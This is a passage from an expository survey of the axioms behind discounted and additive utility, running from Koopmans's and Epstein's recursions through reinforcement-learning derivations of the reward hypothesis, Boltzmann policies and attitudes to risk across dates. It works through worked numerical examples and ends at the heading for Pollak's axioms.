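where V is an aggregator that increases in both arguments. Becker and Boyd give a short proof. Choose any continuation as a reference, and let u(z) be the utility of consuming z first and then having that continuation. If u(z) = u(y), then z and y are equally good before the reference continuation, and hence before every other one, because there is no complementarity. So the first date's consumption affects utility only through u. If two continuations have the same utility, they are also equally good after any first date, by stationarity and the absence of complementarity. So the rest of the stream affects utility only through U(rest).

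The aggregator need not be a sum. For a continuous version of the theatre company's objective, suppose consumption x at each date lies between 0 and 1, and

U(stream) = x + (0.5 + 0.4x) · U(rest).

All five postulates hold. Consuming 0 forever is the worst stream, worth 0, and consuming 1 forever is the best, worth 10. More consumption now improves a stream whatever follows, and a better future improves it whatever comes first.

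As in the theatre example, changing the continuation that two plans share can reverse their ranking. If consumption is 0 forever afterwards, consuming 1 and then 0 is better than consuming 0.5 at both dates, with values of 1 and 0.85 respectively. If consumption is 1 forever afterwards, it is worse, with values of 5.5 and 5.75.

Koopmans excluded such reversals with a stronger postulate, 3′a. It requires that the ranking of two streams that differ only at the first two dates not depend on their common continuation. In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) prove a version of his result in which this postulate is what turns the recursion into a discounted sum.

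*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) shows why a condition on only two dates is enough. If the first two dates are separable, stationarity makes the second and third separable, then the third and fourth, and so on. It also makes the whole future from any date onwards separable. A 1968 theorem by W. M. Gorman extends separability from overlapping groups like these to all groups, and an additive utility then exists, as in Debreu's theorem. Stationarity then makes the weights geometric, by the argument about ratios of weights in the section on time.

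### Habits, satiation and variety

The obvious objection to the postulates is that consumption at one date affects what people want at another. A smoker's habit makes tomorrow's cigarette more valuable, and a large lunch makes dinner less valuable. Frederick and colleagues point out that, under the postulates, a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian food last night. Samuelson expected yesterday's and tomorrow's wine to affect today's trade-off between wine and milk. Koopmans himself wrote that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism" for his assumption.

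Suppose someone scores an Italian dinner at 6 and a Thai dinner at 5, but subtracts 3 if the previous night's dinner was the same. Over three nights, the totals are:

| First two dinners | Then Italian | Then Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, Thai | 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 | 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 |
| Thai, Italian | 5 + 6 + 3 = 14 | 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 |

In each column, both plans have the same third dinner, but that dinner determines which plan is better, so the example violates postulate 3′a. Like the earlier diner's taste for fish after meat, it also violates the weaker postulate of no complementarity, so these preferences do not even satisfy Koopmans's recursion.

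One reply is to enlarge the state, as before, by including the past in the description of each date. "Thai after Italian" then always scores 5 and "Thai after Thai" always scores 2, so the total is again a sum.

The derivation from preferences is harder to repair, because Debreu's theorem needs outcomes that can be combined freely across dates, and "Thai after Italian" cannot follow a Thai dinner. If the first night has two possible descriptions and each later night has four, there are 32 combinations for three nights, but only 8 can occur. The derivation therefore needs different conditions, such as separability of the first and third dinners for each fixed second dinner. The number of descriptions for a night also doubles with each additional dinner remembered, reaching 2^7 = 128 for someone who remembers the last six.

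Adding the past doesn't help when people care about what lies ahead. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 37 undergraduates whether they would rather have dinner at a fancy French restaurant this weekend or next, eating at home on the other weekend. When the third weekend's dinner was also at home, 84% chose to wait. When it was a fancy lobster dinner regardless of their choice, 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend, so at least 15 of the 37 students switched from waiting to going this weekend. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but the comparison tests postulate 3′a almost exactly as Koopmans stated it.

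Loewenstein explains this by saying that people enjoy looking forward to a treat. With a lobster dinner ahead, they already have something to look forward to on the second weekend, so the French dinner adds more to the first weekend than to the second. To represent these preferences as a sum, the description of each weekend would have to include the person's plans. A weekend's score would then depend on later choices, which is awkward for a method that works out the later choices first.

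If the dates are generations instead of days in one life, habits and variety matter less, but Asheim and colleagues object to the same postulate on grounds of fairness. They suggest that one might reasonably prefer the stream (1, 4, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, …) without preferring (1, 4, 2, 2, …) to (2, 2, 2, 2, …). The first choice is a conflict between the two worst-off generations, while in the second the worst-off generation would lose and the best-off would gain.

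They propose recursions in which the present counts only if it is worse off than the future. In one of these,

V(u, U) = (1 − δ)u + δU if u < U, and V(u, U) = U otherwise.

With δ = 0.6 and each period's score equal to consumption, (1, 4, 5, 5, …) is worth 3.16 and (2, 2, 5, 5, …) is worth 3.08. If consumption in both streams is instead 2 from the third date on, the values are 1.6 and 2, so the ranking reverses.

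Asheim and colleagues also prove that postulate 3′a and the rest of their framework conflict with a mild fairness condition. Suppose the present generation is better off than later ones and makes a sacrifice that raises them all to the same higher level. If the present generation is still better off afterwards, the condition requires that the new stream be no worse than the old one. A discounted sum can violate this. At γ = 0.9, lowering the first generation from 20 to 10 to raise all later ones from 1 to 2 reduces the total from 29 to 28. They blame 3′a, but giving up any one of the other conditions, such as continuity, would also remove the conflict, so the theorem doesn't establish which condition to reject.

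### Impatience as a theorem

None of the postulates mentions a preference for having good things early. In the additive case, this preference follows from the requirement that even an endless constant stream has a utility. Give some reference amount a score of 0, let u be the score of another amount, and let R be the utility of consuming that amount forever. Removing the first date leaves the same stream, so

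R = u + γR.

If γ = 1, then u = 0 for every amount, which contradicts sensitivity. If γ > 1, then R = u/(1 − γ), which falls as u rises. Suppose γ = 2, and u is 1 for a day with cake and 0 for a day with bread. Cake for n days followed by bread forever is worth 2^n − 1, so each extra day of cake is an improvement. But cake forever is worth −1, which is worse than bread forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the sufficiently distant future have little influence on the ranking. Requiring that a stream that is better at every date is not worse overall would also be enough. Under either requirement, γ must be less than 1.

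Without postulate 3′a, impatience follows only for some broad classes of streams. HET Website gives an intuition: if one stream is better than another, putting the same first-period outcome in front of both makes them less different, so the difference in utility should shrink. This is not a proof, because the postulates concern only the ranking of streams, and differences in utility have no meaning until one chooses a utility scale.

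The theorem matters to people who think it unfair to give later generations less weight. According to HET Website, sensitivity stops a planner from starving one generation to give all later ones a minuscule gain on the grounds that one generation is a negligible part of an infinite future. Asheim and colleagues cite a related result by Peter Diamond and Menahem Yaari that no continuous ranking of infinite streams can both be indifferent to swapping two generations and treat every gain to any generation as an improvement. Impatience here comes from requiring a continuous ranking over an infinite future, not from observing people's choices.

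### A gap in the proof and its repair

Koopmans speculated that dropping his postulate of a best and a worst stream would allow unbounded utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that his remaining assumptions still imply bounded utility. Suppose consumption can be any non-negative amount, the person ranks all possible streams, and the utilities of streams fill an interval of numbers, as Koopmans assumed. Then every stream with an infinite discounted sum is better than every stream with a finite sum.

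There is no best stream with a finite sum, because a little more consumption at the first date would improve any such stream. There is also no worst stream with an infinite sum, because a little less consumption at one date would make any such stream worse and leave its sum infinite. But if an interval is cut into a lower and an upper part, either the lower part has a largest number or the upper part has a smallest. The two kinds of stream therefore cannot both exist, and since constant streams have finite sums, no stream can have an infinite sum. If the score u were unbounded, however, consumption could grow so fast that every date contributed at least 1 after discounting, which would make the sum infinite. So u has to be bounded, which excludes ordinary choices such as u(x) = √x.

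Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility have the same unintended implication, which Peter Fishburn discovered. In both theories, the source of the trouble is the demand that the person rank everything. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore let the ranking cover a smaller set of streams. The set must contain every stream that is constant from some date on, and it may contain any others that meet these conditions:

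- Order, sensitivity and continuity: the ranking is complete and transitive, the first date matters, and the ranking is continuous among streams that are constant after the same date.
- Constant equivalence: every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than consuming β forever, it remains better when β replaces everything after any sufficiently late date. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".
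- Initial trade-off independence: this is postulate 3′a.
- Stationarity: this must hold for every level of consumption at the first date.

A ranking satisfies all of these if and only if a discounted sum represents it, with 0 < γ < 1, a continuous, nonconstant score u, and a finite total for every stream in the set. The ranking determines γ uniquely, and u up to its zero point and unit.

For example, let u(x) = √x and γ = 0.9. A stream that starts at 1 and grows by 5% per period has a discounted sum of about 12.9, which makes it as good as consuming 1.65 forever. If it grew by 30% per period, its discounted contributions would increase without limit and no constant stream would match it, so the set must exclude it. The conditions identify such streams using only comparisons. An earlier repair by Ronald Hübner and Reinhard Suck used the discount factor and the score function to decide which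 streams to admit, and so assumed part of what it was meant to derive.

The repair makes the theorem correct for unbounded utility, but the theorem still requires initial trade-off independence, so it still does not cover the diner who wants variety.

### When the streams are uncertain

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, applied similar conditions to lotteries over streams. He assumed a continuous von Neumann–Morgenstern utility U and required that the ranking of two uncertain futures not depend on what the person consumes first, and that it stay the same if those futures began today instead.

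For any fixed first consumption c, U(c, rest) and U(rest) then represent the same ranking of lotteries. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit, so

U(c, rest) = v(c) + B(c) · U(rest), with B(c) > 0.

Koopmans's V could be any increasing function of the future's utility, but here V must be linear in that utility. B(c) must also be less than 1. Putting n periods of c in front of two different futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by B(c)^n. In Epstein's main version, streams count as close if they agree for long enough at the start, so by continuity the multiplied difference must go to zero as n grows. Epstein shows that a modified version of the result also holds with Koopmans's measure of distance.

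Impatience now holds for all streams. If consuming c forever is better than consuming c′ forever, then c followed by c′ is better than c′ followed by c, whatever comes afterwards. Lotteries restrict the form of V by adding comparisons that the person has to make consistently. Epstein takes the result as a demonstration of the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience, but the argument does not depend on a risk that the future will not arrive.

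The discount factor can still vary with consumption. The earlier example, with B(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x, satisfies all of Epstein's conditions so far, but its rate of time preference, 1/B(x) − 1, is 100% at a consumption of 0 and about 11% at a consumption of 1. To make the factor constant, Epstein adds the counterpart of postulate 3′a, which requires that the ranking of lotteries over the first two dates not depend on later consumption. Requiring this of the first date alone would not be enough, because in the example lotteries over the first date's consumption rank by expected consumption whatever follows, yet the objective is not a sum.

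A constant discount factor can lead to extreme results in economic models. Becker and Boyd note that a consumer with a constant rate of impatience who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless the two rates are equal. If households differ in their discount factors, the most patient one ends up with all the capital. Impatience that rises with consumption avoids such extremes. In Epstein's model of an economy with a random return on investment, the capital stock settles into a stable distribution, under some further conditions, if the rate of time preference is below the worst return when consumption is very low and above the best return when consumption is very high.

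## Axioms for agents that act in states

For Koopmans and Epstein, any consumption at one date could be followed by any consumption at the next. An agent that moves between states has less freedom, because each step has to start in the state where the previous one ended. If a machine is still good after today's run, tomorrow's step cannot be the replacement of a worn machine. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that trajectories therefore do not form a product space, a set that contains every combination of its parts. They say this is why they need stronger axioms than the older additive theorems.

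Debreu's theorem relies on comparing trajectories that differ in some steps and match in the others, but one cannot always change a step and leave the others as they are. If the changed step ends in a different state, the next step has to change too. If only one action leads from each state to each other state, no step in the middle of a trajectory can change on its own, so many of these comparisons do not exist.

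One can also measure utility using lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does this without requiring a product structure. Three derivations published between 2019 and 2023 keep the theorem's four axioms and add conditions about time. They differ in what the agent ranks and in how strong the added conditions are.

### Dynamic consistency and a variable factor

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) has the agent rank prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy. A prospect is a whole random process, so ranking prospects avoids an ambiguity that arises in ranking single trajectories. Suppose a climber crosses a slope where avalanches are common, and no avalanche occurs. One could judge the climb by the safe arrival or by the risk. Judging the risk requires knowing what the climber would have done in an avalanche. The trajectory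 doesn't include this information, but the policy does because it covers situations that never arise.

Preferences over prospects are hard to observe. An agent only chooses among prospects that start from its current state, but the theorem requires comparisons between prospects with different starting states. Pitis imagines someone making these comparisons from behind a "veil of ignorance", such as the agent's designer, who may be unsure which history the agent's internal state will represent.

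The ranking of prospects must not depend on the date or on what happened before the starting state. If it does, one can redefine the states so that two histories count as the same state only when they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of policies. The condition then holds, but there may be infinitely many states.

Besides a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pitis assumes three things:

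- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same random process from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: after the same action a in state s, the agent prefers continuing with policy Π to continuing with Ω if and only if it prefers Π to Ω when it faces the lottery over next states that a produces.
- Horizon continuity: following Π for n steps and then switching to another policy has nearly the same utility as following Π forever, once n is large enough.

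Dynamic consistency compares the agent's preferences before and after it acts, but not before and after chance selects the next state. A policy Π may be better than another on average over the next states and still be worse in some of them.

To derive the recursion, fix s and a. The utility of taking a and then following Π gives one ranking of continuations, and the expected utility of Π over the next states gives another. Dynamic consistency makes these rankings the same. Both are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so they can differ only in zero point and unit:

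U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)], with Γ(s, a) > 0.

Epstein used the same step for consumption, with the first date's consumption in place of a state and an action. The step doesn't require horizon continuity, which keeps the distant future from dominating an endless process. Horizon continuity also explains why a stationary policy is enough whenever an optimal policy exists. If Π is optimal, it is at least as good as its continuation from every next state. By dynamic consistency, the agent therefore loses nothing by using Π's first rule once and then starting Π from the beginning. It can repeat this any number of times without loss, and by horizon continuity it can use the first rule forever.

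### A cliff walk that no fixed discount factor fits

Standard discounted objectives satisfy all seven axioms, but the axioms do not imply a fixed γ. Pitis shows this with a walker on the side of a cliff that has three parallel paths. The walker walks forever and can jump down one path at a time, but cannot climb back up. These are the utilities of seven walks:

| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
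| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Stay on the middle path for one step, then jump to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then to the low path at once | 70 |
| Stay on the high path for one step, then make the same two jumps | 60 |

Suppose that the state is the walker's current path and that some fixed γ fits these numbers. Staying on the middle path for one step turns a future worth 80 into a walk worth 70, so the reward of that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, one step turns a future worth 70 into a walk worth 60, so its reward must be 60 − 70γ. Repeating a step with reward r forever is worth r/(1 − γ). The middle path forever must therefore be worth more than the high path forever, by

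(10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10,

whatever γ is. At γ = 0.9, for example, the values are −20 and −30. But the walker values the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, so no fixed γ works. Changing the zero point or unit of the utilities does not help, because it cannot reverse the order.

The table can be fitted by giving each path its own discount factor. For a step on the high path, the table requires 50 = R + 50Γ and 60 = R + 70Γ, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. For a step on the middle path, it requires 0 = R + 0 and 70 = R + 80Γ, so Γ = 0.875 and R = 0. The recursion then determines the utilities of longer delays. Staying on the high path for one, two or three steps before jumping is worth 60, 55 or 52.5, and the values approach 50 as the delay grows, as horizon continuity requires.

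Pitis chose the numbers to make this point, so they are not evidence that anyone has such preferences. But the seven axioms don't rule these preferences out, so anyone who considers them irrational needs a further argument. A fixed γ can still reproduce the utility of the best policy, though not always the ranking of worse policies.

The factor may even exceed 1. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle one, and suppose each attempt has R = 25 and Γ = 1.2. A walker who keeps trying, and jumps to the low path after a slip, has a utility X with

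X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80),

so X = 182.5. Each attempt increases the weight of what follows, but another attempt follows only half the time, so the expected weight falls by a factor of 0.6 from one attempt to the next. The rewards of a walker who never trips would add up to infinity, but the probability of never tripping is zero.

Epstein's conditions exclude such factors, because repeating an action with a factor above 1 before two futures would increase the difference between their values without limit. Pitis replies that this argument requires preferences over trajectories that may be impossible. A chess player, for example, has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening move forever. In the machine example, one replacement cannot directly follow another, so a factor of 1.1 for replacement would not make the difference grow without limit if every other step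 had a factor of 0.8.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use simpler objects, namely lotteries over the finite trajectories that a process allows. Write τ·L for trajectory τ followed by lottery L. Their axiom of memorylessness applies whenever L and M start from the state in which τ ends:

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

The proof is similar to the previous one. For a single transition t, the utilities u(t·L) and u(L) rank all lotteries from the next state in the same way, so each is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. If the empty trajectory has utility 0, then

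u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

Two numbers for each transition replace one number for each trajectory. The unit of the rewards is arbitrary, but they have a natural zero point here because the agent also compares each step with the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens.

An agent with memoryless preferences can ignore how it reached its present state when choosing what to do next, but the past can still affect how much that choice matters. Suppose a traveller can drive through a gorge, worth 3, or across a plain, worth 2, and then spend the evening at a concert, worth 4, or at the cinema, worth 3. The gorge is so tiring that either evening activity is then worth only a tenth as much. The concert is better than the cinema after either drive, so the preferences are memoryless. But the gorge followed by the concert is worth 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, while the plain followed by the cinema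 is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so the traveller prefers the combination of the two worse options to that of the two better ones.

To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose the agent compares two lotteries that lead, with probability p, to τ₁·L and τ₁·M respectively, and otherwise to N and K, which may differ. The axiom requires the comparison to come out the same way if another trajectory τ₂ that ends in the same state replaces τ₁ on both sides. An earlier segment must therefore affect neither which continuation is better nor how much better it is. Including N and K makes it possible to test how much better, because a difference between them can offset the difference between L and M only if it has the right size. If N and K are the same, independence removes them from the comparison, and taking τ₂ to be empty then gives memorylessness.

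The proof that m(t) = 1 needs only a fair coin. Let τ be any trajectory that can follow t and whose utility is not 0. The agent is indifferent between two descriptions of the same lottery:

½ τ + ½ nothing ~ ½ nothing + ½ τ.

By the additivity axiom, putting t in front of the first branch on each side preserves the tie:

½ (t·τ) + ½ nothing ~ ½ t + ½ τ.

In utilities, this is

½ [r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] = ½ r(t) + ½ u(τ),

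so m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), and m(t) = 1. If every trajectory that can follow t has utility 0, the multiplier makes no difference, and one can set it to 1 as well. What remains is u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ), the plain sum.

The traveller fails this test. A coin toss between "gorge, then concert" and nothing is worth 1.7, but a toss between the gorge alone and the concert alone is worth 3.5. Both lotteries give a one-half chance of the gorge and a one-half chance of the concert, and they differ only in whether the two occur together.

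Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call their additivity axiom "somewhat difficult to interpret" and mention an easier alternative from Meyer (1976), to be used with memorylessness. It concerns a fair coin toss between two trajectories that pass through the same state. The agent must be indifferent to whether the parts after that state are swapped before the toss. So a toss between "gorge, then concert" and "plain, then cinema" must be as good as one between "gorge, then cinema" and "plain, then concert". The traveller violates this condition, since the first toss is worth 4.2 to them and the second 4.65.

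When utility is a plain sum, preferences from one starting state determine preferences from every state the agent can reach. If a known trajectory leads from the starting state to state s, the utility of any segment from s is the utility of the trajectory followed by the segment, minus the utility of the trajectory alone.

A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, applies when only the result counts, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. It allows one to replace an entire branch, including its starting state, as long as the distribution over final states stays the same. It follows that two routes with the same start and the same end are equally good. If some state s₀ leads to all the others, there is a function φ of states such that a trajectory from s to s′ has the utility

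u = φ(s′) − φ(s).

φ(s) is the sum of the rewards along any route from s₀ to s, since all routes give the same total. A hiker's net gain in altitude has this form, and so do the history-dependent rewards described earlier if whole histories are treated as the states. Every round trip is therefore worth 0. The machine's rewards don't satisfy this, because running a good machine until it is worn and then replacing it earns money and leads back to a good machine.

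### Indifference to which future the agent delays

Bowling and colleagues rank lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. They describe goals independently of the environment, so the ranking covers every history, even those the environment cannot produce. This removes the problem of missing combinations but requires the agent to have preferences about impossible events. Pitis's chess example gives a reason to doubt that requirement.

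Their added axiom states in terms of preferences how much a step reduces the importance of what follows. Suppose that putting transition t in front of two futures A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes the coefficients on each side add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The result is an indifference between two lotteries, which the authors call temporal γ-indifference:

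- With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) the agent gets t·A, and otherwise B.
- With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) the agent gets t·B, and otherwise A.

The axiom requires this for all A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. To recover the recursion, let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and call the utility of t alone r(t). Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with the case γ(t) = 1, in which both probabilities are one half. Suppose t is a dull hour in a waiting room, worth −1, A is a concert worth 10, and B is a short film worth 2. A coin decides between the concert and the film, and the agent must choose which of them the waiting room will precede. If it delays the concert, its expected utility is ½ × 9 + ½ × 2 = 5.5. If it delays the film, its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. Both lotteries give the waiting room, the concert and the film a chance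 of one half each, and they differ only in which event the agent has to wait for. With γ(t) = 1, the agent is indifferent between them, however much better the concert is.

At γ(t) = 0.9, the agent prefers to delay the film, because that lottery is worth 5.4 and the other is worth 5. It becomes indifferent again if the branch that contains the delay has a probability of 1/1.9, or about 0.53. We can therefore infer the agent's discount factor from the probability at which it becomes indifferent.

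Different values of γ(t) produce the usual objectives. A constant value below 1 gives the discounted sum, and a constant value of 1 gives the plain total. A value of 0 ends an episode by making everything after t irrelevant. To include average reward, the authors call one policy at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high for every sufficiently large number of steps. A policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total and stays ahead. This criterion makes finer distinctions than the average does, because a one-time bonus of 5 can decide between policies with equal averages. It can also fail to rank two policies, for example when one policy's total alternates between 1 and 0 forever and the other's is always 0.5.

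Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) = 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any positive number. The axiom assumes that γ(t) is at most 1, a limit that does not follow from the rest of the argument. The original memorylessness axiom excludes γ(t) = 0, because all futures are equally good after an episode ends. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) therefore adds the case of a step after which nothing matters.

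| Source | What the agent ranks | Added axioms | Resulting form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over pairs of state and policy | Irrelevance of unrealisable actions, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(next)], where Γ is positive and may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over the finite trajectories of a process | Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m is positive |
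| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | The same | Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over all finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ lies between 0 and 1 |

### What this settles about the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, formulated in 2004, states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues make this precise by defining a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories and allowing the "sum" to include a factor γ(t) for each transition. Under these definitions, a reward that depends only on the latest transition can represent the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies the four standard axioms and temporal γ-indifference. A revised version of the paper comes with a formal proof in the proof checker Lean.

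The theorem also leads to a procedure for finding each transition's reward and factor. One measures the utility of the transition alone and of the same transition twice in a row. If these are 10 and 19, the reward is 10 and the factor is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. If the transition has utility 0, this formula divides by zero, so one would have to measure the transition followed by a different continuation.

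Whether the hypothesis is true still depends on what "sum" means. If it means a plain sum, the goal must also satisfy Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom. If it means a discounted sum with one γ, the factor in the indifference axiom must be the same for every transition, as in the versions that Shakerinava and colleagues and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) use. The cliff walker needs factors of 0.5 and 0.875, so its preferences fit only the broad reading, which lets the factor vary between transitions.

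"Goals" is just as open to interpretation. If a goal is a single deterministic policy that uses only the current state, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, because the reward can be 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But if a goal is a set of acceptable policies, the hypothesis is false. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments no reward based on the current state and action captures the chosen task, and gives efficient algorithms that determine whether such a reward exists.

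Suppose an agent paints two rooms in a fixed order, each red or blue, and the only requirement is that the colours differ. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rewards for each colour in the first and second room. Both acceptable plans must score higher than both unacceptable ones, but each pair of plans has the same total score, f₁(red) + f₁(blue) + f₂(red) + f₂(blue), so no choice of f₁ and f₂ works. Bowling and colleagues classify such goals as violations of temporal γ-indifference. Including the first room's colour in the state removes the problem, as it did for the diner who wanted variety.

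Another kind of counterexample is a goal that prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches. Here the authors reject the goal, because they assume that policies producing the same histories are equally good. Pitis's axiom of irrelevance of unrealisable actions has the same effect. Ignoring such actions is reasonable if only outcomes matter. But an employer might well prefer a guard who would refuse a bribe to one who would accept it, even if nobody ever offers a bribe.

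The standard axioms are also open to dispute in this setting. A planner with a constraint violates independence. Suppose a delivery firm maximises expected profit, provided that its expected safety margin is not negative:

| Plan | Profit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The firm prefers A to B because B violates the constraint. But suppose a coin toss leads to C half the time and to A or B otherwise. The mixture with A has an expected profit of 0.5, the mixture with B has one of 1.5, and both satisfy the constraint, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues object that what the firm should do after the coin lands then depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. They think this is much harder to defend than a violation of independence as such. A defender of the constraint could answer that the firm is responsible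 for its average safety over all deliveries, not for the safety of each one.

Without continuity, a single number may not be enough to express the reward. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that the agent will not accept even the smallest chance of it in exchange for any ordinary gain. The agent then compares policies first by their probability of avoiding that outcome, and by expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. No finite penalty has this effect, because an ordinary gain would outweigh a small enough chance of it. The recursion still holds, but the reward becomes a list of numbers and the multiplier becomes a matrix. Optimal policies keep many of the properties they have with ordinary rewards. Completeness can also be questioned, because someone may have no view on how much justice to give up for how much mercy, which is different from being indifferent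 between them.

The word "received" does not specify who computes the reward. A designer may observe more than the agent does, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences over the designer's observations. The reward can then depend on things the agent never observes.

Rewards are popular for other reasons too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that much of their history has more to do with computation than with what they can express, since rewards of this kind work with dynamic programming and therefore with many existing algorithms.

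### Randomness that the agent chooses itself

In all three derivations, independence implies that a policy that randomises is worth the average of the actions it may take, so an agent that observes the state never gains by randomising. Many learning programs randomise anyway. A Boltzmann policy, for example, takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in state s, and a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. Such programs often maximise expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. If two actions are worth 10 each and β = 1, the bonus makes the choice between them worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69, rather than the 10 that independence implies.

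Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by restricting where independence applies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency now cover only deterministic policies, so that all randomness comes from the environment. The recursion of 2019 still holds for these. Different axioms govern the agent's own choice among actions:

- Policy independence: the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, not on what else is available.
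- Value independence: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it no longer had that action.
- Monotonicity: better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

Pitis also assumes that the recursion extends to next states in which the agent randomises. If there are at least three actions and the discount factors γ(s, a) are below 1, the axioms hold exactly when the agent follows a Boltzmann policy for some β > 0 and its values satisfy

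V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)E[V(s′)].

The first part of the proof uses the same equation that made discounting exponential in continuous time. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. Suppose the values of a and b differ by d₁ and those of b and c by d₂. Comparing a with b and then b with c must give the same result as comparing a with c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), and ψ is exponential. The second part shows that removing an action of probability p must lower the state's value by −(1/β) ln(1 − p). With β = 1 and three equally good actions, p is 1/3 and the loss is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41.

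The objective is still a sum over steps, but each term now includes a bonus that depends on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the state and the action. We cannot get this objective by scoring each trajectory and taking the expectation.

Factors above 1 cause a difficulty because a Boltzmann policy takes every action some of the time. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. An agent that always takes the safe action gets a total of 20. If β is below about 0.38, the new equation has no finite solution, because the agent takes the risky action often enough for the values to grow without limit. Horizon continuity excludes this example because, under a policy that always takes the risky action, the effect of later rewards does not shrink toward zero.

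The new axioms do not explain why having a choice is valuable in itself, and Pitis acknowledges that the argument assumes it is. Policy independence also gives poor results when some actions are nearly identical. Suppose a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann policy selects one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time. Under the value formula, the nine extra paraphrases also raise the value of the choice by (ln 11 − ln 2)/β, or about 1.7/β, compared with a choice between two distinct responses, although they add almost nothing to what the model can do. One remedy Pitis discusses is to group similar actions, choose a group first, and apply the axioms only within it.

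## Risk: which attitudes an additive return allows

Suppose a fair coin toss decides an agent's rewards on two days. Under one contract, heads pays (10, 10) and tails pays (0, 0). Under another, heads pays (10, 0) and tails pays (0, 10). The total is either 20 or 0 under the first contract and always 10 under the second. An agent that maximises the expected sum of its rewards is still indifferent between them, because the expected reward is 5 on each day under both. The expected sum depends only on each day's own distribution of rewards, so the correlation between the days cannot affect it.

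Discounting does not change this, and neither does a reward that grows more slowly than the money paid. If the reward is the square root of the payment, the agent prefers a sure 5 on a given day to an even chance of 10 or 0, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √10 is about 1.58. It is still indifferent between the contracts, because both give an even chance of √10 on each day. An additive return therefore allows any degree of risk aversion within a single date, but it always makes the agent indifferent to correlation across dates.

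Rohde and Yu explain in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2022) that a person can evaluate such contracts in two orders. One is to work out what each day's gamble is worth and then combine the days, which ignores which outcomes occur together. The other is to combine the days within each possible outcome and then consider the risk, which takes into account which outcomes occur together. Both orders give the same answer for an expected sum.

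### Pollak's axioms

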